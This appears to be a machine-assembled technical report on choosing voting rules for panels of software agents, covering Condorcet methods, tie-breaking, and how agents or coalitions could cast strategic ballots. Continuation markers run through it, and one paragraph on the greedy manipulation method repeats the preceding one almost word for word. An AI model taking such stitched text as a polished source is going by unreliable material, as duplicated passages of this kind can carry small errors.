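I built this profile to make the rules disagree, but they rarely disagree on ordinary ballots. Holliday and Pacuit ran Split Cycle and Schulze's rule on 315 sets of real ballots, with between 3 and 242 options, and got the same winners every time. Most of those sets probably had a Condorcet winner, so this doesn't show how often the two rules agree when there is a cycle.

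### Electing an option from outside the Smith set

Minimax can elect an option that loses to every other option. Suppose three of nine agents rank A > B > C, three rank B > C > A and three rank C > A > B. Four of the nine put a fourth option, D, first, and the other five put it last. A, B and C each lose one comparison by six to three, a margin of 3. D loses all three of its comparisons, but only by five to four, a margin of 1. Minimax elects D because its largest loss is the smallest of the four.

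One argument for Minimax is that D is very close to being the Condorcet winner. If one of the five agents who ranked D last moved it to first, D would beat every rival. This argument is fair when the ballots are noisy but less persuasive when they are accurate, because a majority prefers every other plan to D. A developer who likes Minimax can remove the options outside the Smith set before applying it.

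Black's rule can also pick a winner from outside the Smith set, because a Borda winner may not be in it. Copeland, Ranked Pairs, Schulze, Split Cycle, Kemeny, Nanson and maximal lotteries always choose from within the set.

### When raising an option makes it lose

Under a monotonic rule, a winner never loses because an agent ranked it higher. Minimax is monotonic because moving A up a ballot can't increase A's losses or shrink any rival's losses. Copeland, Ranked Pairs, Schulze, Split Cycle, Kemeny and Black are monotonic too.

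Rules that remove options in rounds usually aren't, because moving the winner up can change which rival goes out first. Here is an example for IRV within the Smith set, with 17 agents:

| Ranking | Before | After two agents raise A |
|---|---|---|
| A > B > C | 6 | 8 |
| B > C > A | 6 | 4 |
| C > A > B | 5 | 5 |

Both profiles produce cycles. Before the change, C is eliminated with five first-place votes, and A beats B by 11 to 6. After the change, B is eliminated with four, its ballots pass to C, and C beats A by 9 to 8. A loses because two agents moved it from last place to first. Nanson's rule can fail in a similar way.

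Maximal lotteries can also lower an option's chance of winning when an agent ranks it higher. If two agents join the nine-agent cycle, one ranking A > B > C and the other C > B > A, their ballots cancel out, so the margins and probabilities stay the same. If the second of these agents then moves A above B, A's margin over B grows from 3 to 5. The probabilities become 5/11 for A, 1/11 for B and 5/11 for C, so A's chance falls from 56% to 45%. A's bigger win over B makes C more useful to a player in the game, so C gains probability, partly from A.

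If an agent ranked a plan higher and this made the plan lose, the agent's owner could reasonably complain. Monotonicity rules this out, so it seems worth requiring when agents represent different parties, unless an IRV hybrid's resistance to strategic ballots matters more.

### How often the rules tie

Ties are common in small panels because few margins are possible. When three agents produce a cycle among three options, each majority wins by two to one, so none is weaker than the others. *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (2026) uses such a cycle to show that the ballots alone sometimes can't break a tie fairly. Relabelling A as B, B as C and C as A gives back the same set of ballots, so they provide no reason to choose one option over another.

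Larger panels tie less often, but ties are still common. If nine agents each pick one of the three rotations at random, the weakest majority in the cycle is tied with another in 32% of cycles. In a simulation of 1,000 cycles with 75 voters and four options, *Minimax is the best electoral system after all* (2016) found that Minimax tied in 386. Both figures cover only votes without a Condorcet winner. Most rules tied in only about 5% of all the real elections that Boehmer and Schaar sampled, but at least three times as often in those without a Condorcet winner.

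Copeland and Split Cycle can tie even when all the margins differ, Copeland because it ignores margins and Split Cycle because it can discard every loss of more than one option. According to *The River Method* (2025), Ranked Pairs and Schulze always produce a single winner in that case. When Holliday and Pacuit simulated 5,001 voters ranking ten options at random, Split Cycle left more than one winner about 20% of the time and Schulze about 2%, while the Smith set had more than one member about 50% of the time. They accept the extra ties because Split Cycle never makes a winning option lose when a rival it beats joins the ballot, whereas Schulze and Ranked Pairs sometimes do. Their later rule, Stable Voting, narrows Split Cycle's winners and elects D in the 25-agent example.

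### Computing the winner

| Rule | Always within the Smith set | Monotonic | Tied winners | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Yes | Yes | In every three-option cycle | Very short |
| Minimax | No | Yes | When the smallest largest losses are equal | Very short |
| Ranked Pairs | Yes | Yes | Only if some margins are equal or zero | Short with a fixed tie-break |
| Schulze | Yes | Yes | Only if some margins are equal or zero | Short |
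| Split Cycle | Yes | Yes | Can happen even when margins differ | Short |
| Kemeny | Yes | Yes | When the best orders have equal totals | Grows very fast with the number of options |
| IRV within the Smith set | Yes | No | In any round | Short with a fixed tie-break |
| Maximal lottery | Yes | No | Draws at random in every cycle | Short |

Every rule here except the IRV hybrids can work from a table of pairwise results. For nine agents and ten options, a program makes 405 comparisons to fill that table. Finding the strongest paths for Schulze's rule then takes about a thousand small steps, and standard linear programming software can compute the lottery.

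Kemeny's rule is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for every large case. This rarely matters to a panel. A program can directly check all 24 possible orders of four options, or all 3,628,800 orders of ten. Fifteen options have about 1.3 trillion orders, but a program can avoid listing them by finding the best order for each of the 32,768 subsets of options, using the results for smaller subsets to work out larger ones. With hundreds of options, another rule would be more practical.

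Ranked Pairs can become hard to compute when margins are equal. The tied pairs have to be processed in some order, and different orders can elect different options. One fair approach is to find every option that could win under some order, but *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (2017) proves that deciding whether a given option is among them is NP-complete with as few as eight voters. The difficulty comes from the number of options, so the computation is manageable when the ballot is short. *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method* (Döring, Malanowski and Neubert, 2025) shows that all the possible winners can be found quickly under River, a close relative of Ranked Pairs.

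### A tie-break that anyone can check

The simplest tie-break is a fixed order of the options. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* registers one before its tests and uses it for every voting rule, which makes the results reproducible. But in a real vote, a fixed order favours whichever option someone put at the top. With three agents and Minimax, that option would win every cycle. Zavist and Tideman suggested using one voter's ballot as the order for Ranked Pairs, but this gives the agent who cast that ballot extra power.

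Letting a coordinator break ties as they arise is worse. *How Hard Is It to Control an Election by Breaking Ties?* (2013) points out that rules with several rounds can give the coordinator several ties to break. In the 25-agent example, A and C tie for last place under IRV. Removing A elects C, while removing C elects D. The paper proves that finding the right sequence of tie-breaks can be hard in the worst case, but a program could try every sequence on a ballot with four options.

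A random order avoids these problems if nobody can choose or predict it. A panel could use this procedure:

1. Before voting starts, publish the options, the counting program, the rule and the treatment of tied or missing rankings. Name a public source of random numbers and a time after voting closes, and commit to using the number it produces then.
2. When voting closes, publish a cryptographic hash of all the ballots. This is a short code that would change if anyone altered a ballot. Let each agent check that the program recorded its own ballot correctly.
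3. Use the random number to shuffle the options into a priority order. Do this for every vote, even if there is no tie, so that nobody can decide whether to make a draw.
4. Elect the Condorcet winner if there is one. Otherwise apply the chosen rule.
5. If several options tie for the win, elect the one highest in the priority order. If options tie for removal during the count, remove the lowest.
6. Publish the ballots, the random number, the priority order and each step of the count. If the ballots must stay private and the rule needs only pairwise results, publish those instead and let an auditor check them against the ballots.

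Ranked Pairs also needs a rule for ordering majorities of equal size. The program can first accept the majority whose winner is higher in the priority order. If the same option wins both, the program can first accept the majority whose loser is higher in that order.

Suppose three agents' ballots form a perfect cycle and the panel uses Minimax. All three plans tie, and the random number gives the order C, A, B, so C wins. Each plan had a one-in-three chance of winning before the draw. Anyone who reruns the program with the same ballots and the same random number will also get C.

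## Strategic ballots and how far each rule resists them

Anyone can confirm the winner by rerunning a published count, but a recount can't show whether the agents ranked the plans sincerely. An agent that acts for one of several firms may get a plan it prefers by submitting a false ranking, and a group of agents can sometimes do this when no single agent could. Every practical voting rule allows some such manipulation, though some allow it far more often than others.

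### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published proofs of the same result in 1973 and 1975. Shah lists its conditions in lecture slides for a computer science course. When there are three or more options and agents may submit any ranking, no voting rule can have all four of these properties:

- The same ballots always produce the same winner.
- Every option wins under some set of ballots.
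- No agent is a dictator, whose first choice always wins.
- No agent can ever gain by submitting a false ranking.

Agents have no reason to lie under a rule that always elects the same option or one that always adopts agent 1's first choice, but neither rule is useful to a panel. When a panel with an odd number of agents chooses between two options, majority rule has all four properties. Agents have no reason to lie in that case, because voting for the option they like less can only help it win.

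The proof is short for two agents and three plans. Suppose no agent can gain from a false ballot, and a plan that both agents rank first always wins. *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (2026), a set of lecture notes, starts by showing that a plan then can't win if both agents prefer the same other plan to it. Suppose agent 1 ranks A > B > C and agent 2 ranks B > A > C. C can't win, because both agents prefer A to it. Say the rule elects A.

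If agent 2 submits B > C > A instead, C still can't win, because both ballots put B above it. B can't win either, or agent 2 would have gained from a false ballot. So A wins even when agent 2 ranks it last. An agent that really ranks A last would gain from any ballot that produced a different winner, so no such ballot exists. Agent 1 can also swap B and C without changing the result, since otherwise it would gain by submitting A > B > C. Agent 1 therefore gets A whenever it ranks A first.

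The same reasoning applies to B and C. Either agent 1 gets B whenever it ranks B first, or agent 2 gets C whenever it ranks C first. The second is impossible because A wins when agent 1 ranks A first and agent 2 ranks C first, so the first must hold. A similar argument shows that agent 1 also gets C whenever it ranks C first, which makes it a dictator. If the rule had elected B at the start, agent 2 would be the dictator. A longer argument extends the result to any number of agents.

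Asking for scores instead of rankings doesn't prevent strategic voting. Durand, Mathieu and Noirie (2016), in *Can a Condorcet Rule Have a Low Coalitional Manipulability?*, point out that Gibbard's original theorem covers ballots of any kind, including grades. Picking one agent at random and adopting its first choice gives no agent a reason to lie, but it leaves the result largely to chance.

Restricting the ballots works better when the options have a natural order. If an odd number of vehicles are choosing a common speed and may submit only single-peaked rankings, no group of them can manipulate a Condorcet rule. The program must have the order in advance and reject ballots that are not single-peaked, such as 70 > 90 > 80. Durand and colleagues warn that if voters may submit any ranking, some profiles can be manipulated even when every sincere ranking is single-peaked.

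### Burying the Condorcet winner

Suppose nine agents have these true preferences, and the panel uses Minimax, which elects the option whose largest loss is smallest:

| Number of agents | True ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A > B > C |
| 2 | B > A > C |
| 1 | B > C > A |
| 2 | C > B > A |

B is the Condorcet winner. The four agents in the top row prefer A, so they submit A > C > B, burying B below C, a plan they like less than B.

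| Pair | Sincere ballots | After four agents bury B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | B wins, 5 to 4 | B wins, 5 to 4 |
| B and C | B wins, 7 to 2 | C wins, 6 to 3 |
| A and C | A wins, 6 to 3 | A wins, 6 to 3 |

The false ballots create a cycle in which A has the smallest loss, so Minimax elects A. Ranked Pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle would elect A too. All four agents have to take part, because if only three of them bury B, A and B tie.

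A coalition can replace a Condorcet winner B with an option A that it prefers only by changing its ballots so that there is no Condorcet winner. Its members already rank A above B, so they can't improve A's result in that comparison. A still loses to B and can't become the Condorcet winner. The coalition must therefore make B lose to another option and rely on the rule's way of resolving cycles to elect A.

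The two agents who rank B > A > C could respond by burying A, submitting B > C > A. C would then beat A five to four and B six to three, making C the Condorcet winner. This would punish the four agents, who rank C last, but the two also rank C last. The threat might deter the four from burying if they believed it. If both groups bury, the panel adopts C, the plan that six of its nine members like least.

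IRV within the Smith set resists the original burying. After the four agents bury B, C has the fewest first places and is eliminated, its two ballots pass to B, and B beats A by five to four. The four agents would need B to be eliminated first, but B has three of the nine first places. At best, one of them could rank C first instead of A, which would leave all three options tied with three first places each, and they would have to hope that the tie-break eliminates B.

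If these plans were speeds, with B in the middle, the program could also have rejected the false A > C > B ballots, because they rank B last and none of the nine sincere ballots does.

No way of resolving cycles prevents burying altogether. Durand and colleagues show this with three agents. Suppose their ballots are A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, and the rule elects A from this cycle. If the first agent's true ranking is A > C > B, then C is the Condorcet winner on sincere ballots. By burying C below B, the first agent creates the cycle and gets A elected. If the rule elects B or C from the cycle instead, one of the other agents has the same opportunity under a different set of sincere ballots.

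### How much agreement each rule needs

Durand's paper of July 2026 compares most of the standard rules for ranked ballots by how often voters can manipulate them. It counts a profile as manipulable if some group of voters could change their ballots and elect an option that every member of the group prefers to the sincere winner. The group can be any size and knows all the ballots, and the other voters don't change theirs in response.

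The paper uses perturbed culture, in which a larger θ means that more voters share one ranking while the rest vote at random. Each rule has a threshold. As the electorate grows, the probability that a coalition can manipulate the vote tends to one if θ is below the threshold, and to zero if θ is above it. The formulas give these thresholds for three, five and ten options:

| Rule | Three options | Five options | Ten options |
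|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimax, Ranked Pairs, Schulze | 1/7 (14%) | 1/7 (14%) | 1/7 (14%) |
| Kemeny, Nanson | 1/7 (14%) | 1/5 (20%) | 8/35 (23%) |
| Plurality | 1/7 (14%) | 3/13 (23%) | 2/7 (29%) |
| Copeland | Depends on the tie-break | 1/4 (25%) | 1/4 (25%) |
| Black | 1/4 (25%) | 1/4 (25%) | 1/4 (25%) |
| Borda | 1/4 (25%) | 1/2 (50%) | 8/11 (73%) |

A lower threshold is better because less agreement among voters is then enough to protect the rule from manipulation. If 15% of a large electorate shares a ranking and the rest rank the five options at random, a coalition can almost never manipulate IRV, Minimax, Ranked Pairs or Schulze, but can almost always manipulate the other rules in the table.

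Under plurality, the threshold depends on whether a rival's supporters outnumber the voters who rank the favourite first, where the favourite is the top option in the shared ranking. With five options, the favourite gets first places from all the voters who share that ranking, a fraction θ of the total, and from a fifth of the random voters. Half of the random voters prefer any given rival to the favourite, and they can all vote for that rival. If θ is 0.2, the favourite has 36% of the first places, but 40% of voters prefer the rival, so they can elect it. If θ is 0.25, the favourite has 40% and the rival's supporters make up only 37.5%, so they fail.

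IRV is harder to manipulate because a coalition has to get the favourite eliminated. Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, explains why this fails. When *k* options remain, the favourite's share of first places is

θ + (1 − θ)/*k*

This is above the average of 1/*k* whenever θ is positive. The voters who supply those first places prefer the favourite to every remaining rival, so they have no reason to join a coalition for one of them. An option with more than the average share of first places can't be in last place, so the count never removes it. Durand calls an option with this advantage in every possible group of remaining options a super Condorcet winner. The same result holds for several variants of IRV, including IRV within the Smith set.

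Mixed preferences therefore increase the risk of manipulation. A coalition for a rival is too small to succeed when nearly everyone favours the same option, but it grows and the winner's lead shrinks as preferences become more evenly split. A sincere cycle is the extreme case, because a majority prefers some other option to whichever one wins. Under almost any common rule, that majority could elect the option it prefers.

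Choosing a Condorcet rule doesn't guarantee protection from strategic ballots. With five options, Copeland and Black have higher thresholds than plurality. The three thresholds are equal with six options, and plurality's is the highest with seven or more.

When θ is exactly zero, so that rankings are fully random, even IRV loses its near-complete protection. De Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026) proved in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* that the probability that a coalition can manipulate IRV then approaches a limit below one as the electorate grows. The limit is one for Minimax, plurality and Borda, and also for plurality with a runoff between the top two when there are at least four options.

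These thresholds don't give the exact risk for a panel of nine. In a large electorate, the share of voters with the common ranking is almost exactly the share expected from θ. On a panel of nine with θ at 0.2, there is a 13% chance that no agent adopts the shared ranking and a 9% chance that four or more do. On such a panel, the probability of manipulation therefore falls gradually as θ rises, without a sharp drop at the threshold. The order of the rules by resistance to manipulation is more likely to hold for small panels than the exact thresholds are.

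### What protects a Condorcet winner

The 1/7 threshold for Minimax comes from what Durand calls a pair-safe Condorcet winner. An option W is pair-safe if, for any two rivals X and Y, the agents who rank W above both X and Y outnumber those who prefer X to W.

Suppose a coalition wants X to replace W and buries W below Y. The agents who rank W above both X and Y prefer W to X, so they won't join, and W keeps at least their votes against Y. X can get votes against W only from agents who truly prefer X to W. If more agents rank W above both X and Y than prefer X to W, W's worst result is better than X's, and Minimax won't elect X. Ranked Pairs, Schulze and Split Cycle give W the same protection.

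In the burying example, only three agents rank B above both A and C, while four prefer A to B, so B isn't pair-safe and those four can unseat it. If one of the four really ranked B > A > C, four agents would rank B above both A and C and only three would prefer A to B, making B pair-safe. Those three could still create a cycle by burying B, but B would lose to C by only five to four, while A would lose to B by six to three. Minimax would elect B. Copeland's rule ignores the size of each win, so the three plans would tie, and the tie-break might elect A.

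In perturbed culture, a share θ + (1 − θ)/3 of voters rank the favourite above any two given rivals, because a random voter does so one time in three. A share (1 − θ)/2 prefer a given rival to the favourite. The favourite is pair-safe when

θ + (1 − θ)/3 > (1 − θ)/2

which gives θ > 1/7. If θ is 0.1, the two sides are 40% and 45%, so the coalition can win. If θ is 0.2, they are about 47% and 40%, and it can't.

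Kemeny and Nanson need more agreement because they add up results against several rivals. A coalition can give the Condorcet winner several small losses that together outweigh the one large loss of the coalition's own candidate. Copeland and Black need the most agreement of the Condorcet rules. They are protected when there is a resistant Condorcet winner, an option that, for any two rivals, more than half of the voters rank above both. No coalition can make such an option lose a comparison, so it stays the Condorcet winner and every Condorcet rule elects it. Replacing the right-hand side of the inequality with one half gives the threshold of 1/4.

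### Tests on film ratings and elections

Durand tested these predictions on Netflix users' film ratings and on ballots from 162 American elections collected by the organisation FairVote. Each vote had 3 to 11 options and at least 1,000 voters. Software broke ties and filled in missing rankings at random, several times for each vote, which produced 11,215 Netflix profiles and 10,044 FairVote profiles. It then searched each profile for a coalition that could succeed.

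Rules with the same predicted threshold behaved almost identically. Among votes with at least five options, the rates for Minimax, Ranked Pairs and Schulze differed by less than half a percentage point in both datasets. Coalitions could manipulate these rules in almost all profiles without a pair-safe Condorcet winner, and in almost no others. Minimax, Kemeny and plurality had the same rates on three-option film votes, then separated in that order as the number of options grew, as the formulas predict. The model was less accurate for some rarer rules, including Bucklin and Coombs.

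Film votes were much easier to manipulate than elections, but the ranking of the rules was nearly the same in both datasets. This is the best evidence that the ranking reflects the rules and not one kind of voter. IRV's manipulability rate stayed below 12% on the Netflix data for every number of options. In the 2025 tests, Durand found that IRV was immune to manipulation in about 96% of profiles in each dataset. A super Condorcet winner existed in 94% of the film profiles and 96% of the election profiles, which accounts for nearly all of that immunity.

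In 2023, Nokia recommended IRV or a similar rule for software agents. In its film simulations, coalitions could manipulate IRV and its close variants in under 5% of votes, a two-round system in over 40% and plurality in over 80%. One reason for the recommendation is that strategic voting gives more power to voters who know how others will vote, and software may have the computing capacity to exploit complicated rules.

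Voters can still manipulate IRV. In one of Nokia's examples, 45 voters rank A > B > C, 40 rank B > C > A and 15 rank C > A > B. IRV eliminates C and elects A. If the 40 voters whose favorite is B rank C first instead, a tactic called compromising, C wins outright with 55 first places, and they get their second choice instead of their last. The tactic works here because 55 of the 100 voters prefer C to A.

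The simulated coalitions did not have to find members, agree on a plan or keep it secret. De Panafieu and colleagues therefore treat the rates as measuring regret, or how often some group would discover after a sincere vote that it could have done better by voting differently. Durand and colleagues cite the 2002 French presidential election, after which left-wing voters learned that uniting behind the main left-wing candidate would probably have stopped the main right-wing one. Coordination is much easier when one firm runs four of the nine agents on a panel, so the rates may be closer to the real risk in that case.

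### Adding a Condorcet check to another rule

A designer can add a Condorcet check to any rule by electing the Condorcet winner when there is one and using the original rule otherwise. Black's rule does this with Borda. Durand and colleagues proved that adding the check never makes a profile manipulable if it wasn't already, provided that under the original rule, any majority that knows the other ballots can elect whatever option it wants. Plurality, IRV, Borda and approval voting all meet this condition. A rule that elects the option with the fewest last places may not meet it.

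The proof starts from a profile where nobody can manipulate the original rule, which elects W:

1. No majority prefers another option to W, or that majority could have elected it. So no other option is the Condorcet winner, and the modified rule also elects W.
2. Suppose a coalition now changes its ballots to make X win under the modified rule. At most half the voters prefer X to W, and false ballots from agents who already prefer X can't increase that number. X therefore isn't the Condorcet winner.
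3. X must have won through the original rule. The same false ballots would then have worked under the original rule, which contradicts the starting point.

The check makes a rule strictly less manipulable if the original rule sometimes fails to elect a resistant Condorcet winner, as IRV does. In an example from Durand, nine agents rank five plans. One agent ranks A first. Each of the other four plans is the first choice of two agents, who rank A second. For any two of A's rivals, five agents rank A above both, so A is a resistant Condorcet winner and no coalition could unseat it under a Condorcet rule. But IRV eliminates A in the first round because only one agent ranks it first. Seven agents prefer A to whichever plan wins, and they could have elected A by ranking it first.

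IRV hybrids that first check for a Condorcet winner are less manipulable on average, but not on every profile. In the main example, where four agents rank A > B > C, three C > B > A and two B > C > A, IRV elects C. The four agents who prefer A could elect B instead by ranking it first. With a Condorcet check, B wins on the honest ballots without an IRV count. But the three agents who prefer C can then bury B by submitting C > A > B. This creates a cycle, the count falls back on IRV, and C wins. Under Minimax, the same false ballots would elect A, the three agents' last choice.

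The theorem compares a rule only with its own modified version. The thresholds show that a Condorcet rule can be easier to manipulate than a different, non-Condorcet rule. With five options, adding the check to Borda lowers its threshold from 1/2 to 1/4, but the resulting rule, Black's, still does slightly worse than plurality. Durand and colleagues conclude that a designer who wants the least manipulable rule that meets the paper's condition can find one among Condorcet rules.

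If agents may rank options equally, the check must use a stricter definition of a Condorcet winner. Against each rival, the winner must be preferred by more than half of all agents, including those who are indifferent. Suppose two of five agents prefer X to Y, one prefers Y to X and two are indifferent. X has more support than Y, but not a majority of the panel. Durand and colleagues show that counting this as a win can create opportunities for manipulation that the original rule didn't have.

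For agents with conflicting interests, these results support using a hybrid such as IRV within the Smith set. It elects the Condorcet winner on the submitted ballots and belongs to the family of rules that did best in the simulations. However, raising an option on a ballot can make that option lose. If a panel considers that unacceptable, Minimax, Ranked Pairs and Schulze are the next best of the Condorcet rules in the table. The comparison matters much less for a panel seeking a correct answer.

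### Strategic approval ballots

Durand's 2026 study leaves out approval voting because its model generates only rankings. The 2023 simulations behind Nokia's advice included it, counting three stars or more as approval of a film. In those simulations, coalitions could manipulate any Condorcet rule in at most about 93% of the film profiles and 59% of the election profiles, because the rest had a resistant Condorcet winner. They could manipulate approval voting in a larger share of both.

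Approval voting is immune to manipulation when each agent considers every option either good or bad. *The Obnoxious Facility Location Game with Dichotomous Preferences* (2021) credits this result for single voters to Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn, and proves that a version with weighted votes also resists manipulation by groups. In ordinary approval voting, suppose a coalition wants to replace the sincere winner, which all its members consider bad, with an option they all consider good. Their sincere ballots already approve the good option and not the winner, so they can't add votes to one or take votes away from the other. If the personal assistants choosing a meeting time care only whether their owners can attend, none of them has anything to gain by lying.

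*Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) notes that this protection disappears when agents have finer preferences. Suppose every agent in the burying example approves the top two plans in its true ranking. B wins with nine approvals to A's six and C's three. If the four agents who prefer A stop approving B, A wins by six to five. The two agents who rank B > A > C can then stop approving A, which makes B win again by five to four, whereas burying A under Minimax elects C.

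Every ballot in this sequence is sincere in one sense, because each agent approves its favourites down to some cutoff without skipping any. The agents change only the cutoff. The political scientist Richard Niemi objected in 1984 that having several sincere ballots to choose from pushes voters to think strategically. But strategic voting doesn't necessarily lead to a bad result.

In *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, Laslier (2006) worked out which options a rational voter should approve. The method is named after the published version, *The Leader Rule* (2009). An agent approves every option it prefers to the expected winner, and approves the expected winner only if it prefers that option to the expected runner-up. In the example, if everyone expects B to win with A second, four agents approve only A, three approve only B, and two approve both B and C. B gets five approvals,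 A four and C two, so B wins as expected.

Laslier proved that if voters follow this rule and their expectations are correct, the Condorcet winner wins whenever there is one. Suppose B wins and A comes second. B's approvals come from everyone who prefers B to A, and A's come from everyone who prefers A to B, so B beats A head to head. Any other option's approvals come from the voters who prefer it to B. It finished behind A, which fewer than half the voters approved, so it also loses to B.

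This is compatible with the high rates in the simulations, which start from fixed approval ballots and test whether one coalition could gain if all other ballots stay the same, whereas Laslier examines where the vote ends up when everyone responds to the same expectations. Laslier's result assumes a very large electorate, no tied totals and a small, independent chance that each approval goes unrecorded. These recording errors give voters a reason to consider close contests that would otherwise never happen.

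A different model of uncertainty can reverse the conclusion. *Condorcet Consistency of Approval Voting* assumes that the number of voters is random, and gives an example in which an option that more than half of the voters rank first can lose. Voters may also fail to form correct expectations. *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* (2020) simulated voters who all adjust their approvals after seeing the previous result. Some electorates cycled without settling on the Condorcet winner. In an especially bad case with a modified leader rule, only 3 of 30 possible outcomes led to the Condorcet winner's election.

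A panel of nine doesn't fit Laslier's assumptions well. One agent can easily change the result, and because the agents vote privately, they have no poll showing which option is likely to win. If the agents can sort the options into acceptable and unacceptable, they have no reason to vote strategically under approval voting. If they have finer preferences, the winner may depend on how well each agent guesses the others' ballots.

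## What automated voters can find and exploit

The coalition rates in the previous section assume that voters know every ballot and can work out which false ballots will succeed. That calculation isn't hard for a panel choosing among a few options, so it can't protect the vote by being too hard to finish, as researchers once hoped it could. An agent's knowledge of the other ballots matters much more.

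### Computing a false ballot

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, considered a single voter who knows all the other ballots and wants to elect a particular option, X. Under many rules, the voter can find a suitable ballot like this:

1. Rank X first.
2. In the next position, put any remaining option that can go there without stopping X from winning.
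3. Repeat until the ballot is full. If no remaining option fits, no ballot will elect X.

"The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election" (Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, 1989) proves that a voter who knows the other ballots can use a greedy method to find a ballot that makes their preferred option win, whenever one exists, under plurality, Borda, Minimax or Copeland. The method ranks the preferred option first, then fills each following place with any option that can go there without stopping the preferred option from winning. With ten options it checks at most 45 placements.

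The method fails for a version of Copeland's rule used in chess tournaments. If several options tie for the most wins, the rule adds up the Copeland scores of the rivals each one beat and elects the option with the highest sum. Moving one option up the ballot can therefore help a different option that beat it, so the voter can't fill the positions one at a time. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a successful ballot is NP-complete, although counting the votes is still easy. They suggested that such a rule might be safe in practice even though it can be manipulated in principle.

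Other researchers found the same kind of hardness in IRV and Ranked Pairs. *Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules* (Narodytska, Walsh and Xia, 2011) showed it for Nanson's rule and for Baldwin's rule, which removes the option with the lowest Borda score in each round. A single voter can easily manipulate the Borda count, so the hardness of these two rules comes from their elimination rounds. By contrast, Parkes and Xia found a fast method for one voter to manipulate Schulze's rule, and *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (2013) extended the result to coalitions.

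All these hardness results depend on the number of options growing without limit. With five options there are only 120 rankings, so an agent that knows the other ballots can run the count with each ranking and submit the one that gives the result it prefers. This works for every rule in this report, and an agent that can run code needs only a short program.

Coalitions have more combinations of ballots to test than single agents do, but not too many for a small panel. Only the number of copies of each ranking matters, so four agents can submit 126 different sets of ballots with three options and about 9.1 million with five. A firm running four of the nine agents could test all of them.

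Even long ballots give little protection against manipulation. *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (Walsh, 2009) tested IRV with up to 128 options and 128 voters. The ballots included random rankings, correlated rankings and samples from real votes, such as one in which ten teams of scientists ranked 32 trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft. In millions of elections, a program either found a successful false ballot for one voter or proved that none existed, usually within seconds and always within a few minutes. On random rankings, the work grew by about 0.8% with each added option, compared with 62% under the best worst-case bound known at the time.

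Parkes and Xia recommended Ranked Pairs over Schulze's rule partly because its manipulation problems were NP-hard, which seemed to make it harder to exploit. But *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (2012) shows that these problems become tractable once the number of options is fixed. A panel choosing among five plans therefore has no reason to prefer Ranked Pairs on these grounds.

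### What neural networks learned from partial information

An agent that can't see the other ballots has to choose a ranking that does well on average over all the ballots the others might have cast. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested whether neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights) could learn to do this.

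"Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information" describes training more than 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes. Each network acted as one voter in elections with 5, 6, 10, 11, 20 or 21 voters and three to six options, while everyone else voted sincerely. The elections used eight voting rules: plurality, IRV, Borda, Black, Minimax, Nanson, Split Cycle and Stable Voting. The network received its own utility for each option and one kind of information about the vote, then chose a ranking to submit, which could be its sincere one.

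The researchers generated preferences with a two-dimensional spatial model, a uniform model similar to Merrill's random society, and the Mallows model, in which rankings cluster around a common order.

The researchers scored each ballot by how much it raised the voter's expected utility compared with a sincere ballot, as a share of the gap between the voter's best and worst options. Suppose an agent values A at 1, B at 0.6 and C at 0. A false ballot that changes the winner from C to B scores 0.6, and one that changes it from B to C scores −0.6. Networks that take bad risks therefore get lower average scores over thousands of elections. For comparison, the researchers also computed the average score of an ideal manipulator that sees every ballot.

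Borda was highly manipulable, and smaller networks could learn to exploit it than were needed to exploit Stable Voting. Black's rule, which falls back on Borda, was also vulnerable. Across all three preference models, Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable rules. In the spatial model, no network learned to profit by manipulating Minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson. In the other two models, networks did learn to profit against Nanson, even though manipulating it is NP-hard.

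The value of the information depended on the rule:

| Information given to the network | How much it helped |
|---|---|
| Number of first places for each option | Helped against plurality, but with six options was almost useless against the other rules |
| Order of the options by first places | About as useful as the exact numbers against plurality |
| Winner if everyone votes sincerely | Gave 30–40% of the ideal manipulator's gain against IRV, but little or nothing against Minimax and Split Cycle |
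| Winner of each head-to-head comparison | Enough to profit against all eight rules in the uniform and Mallows models |
| Order of the margins by size | About as useful as the exact margins against Borda and Black |
| Exact margins | Much better than the head-to-head winners only against Borda and Black |

At least under a Condorcet rule, telling agents which options beat which head-to-head is riskier than telling them how many first-place votes each option has. A poll that reveals only the likely winner gives an agent little help in manipulating Minimax but considerable help in manipulating IRV.

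Using an odd number of agents also makes manipulation harder under some rules. A single voter could barely manipulate Stable Voting with 11 voters but did better with 10, because an even number allows two options to tie head to head. As options were added, the ideal manipulator gained more from manipulation, but the networks achieved a smaller share of that gain.

The study gives stronger evidence against Borda than for Minimax, because a network that learns to profit shows that the rule can be exploited, but where one fails, a larger network or a different method might still succeed. Each network also had to learn a general policy from examples, whereas an agent that can run code can calculate the best response to a particular vote. On a panel of nine with three options, the other eight agents can submit only 1,287 different sets of ballots. A program can list them all, discard those that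 conflict with what the agent knows, and compare how well each of the agent's six possible rankings does against the rest. With five options there are about 1.3 trillion sets, so the program would have to work from a sample.

The calculation still needs a realistic estimate of how likely each set is. The networks had an advantage here because they were trained on elections drawn from the same preference model as the test elections. An agent facing eight unfamiliar agents would have to guess how their preferences are distributed.

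One system for language-model agents relies on Borda despite this kind of evidence. *Lark* (Tanugula, Chintapalli and Chandra, 2025) describes a program that proposes strategies, simulates how different stakeholders would rank them, and combines the rankings with a Borda count that gives some stakeholders more weight. The paper calls this method "robust to strategic manipulation" but doesn't test it with strategic voters. It does report that replacing the count with simple averaging lowered the quality of the chosen strategies by 2.4 points out of 50, but this doesn't measure resistance to manipulation.

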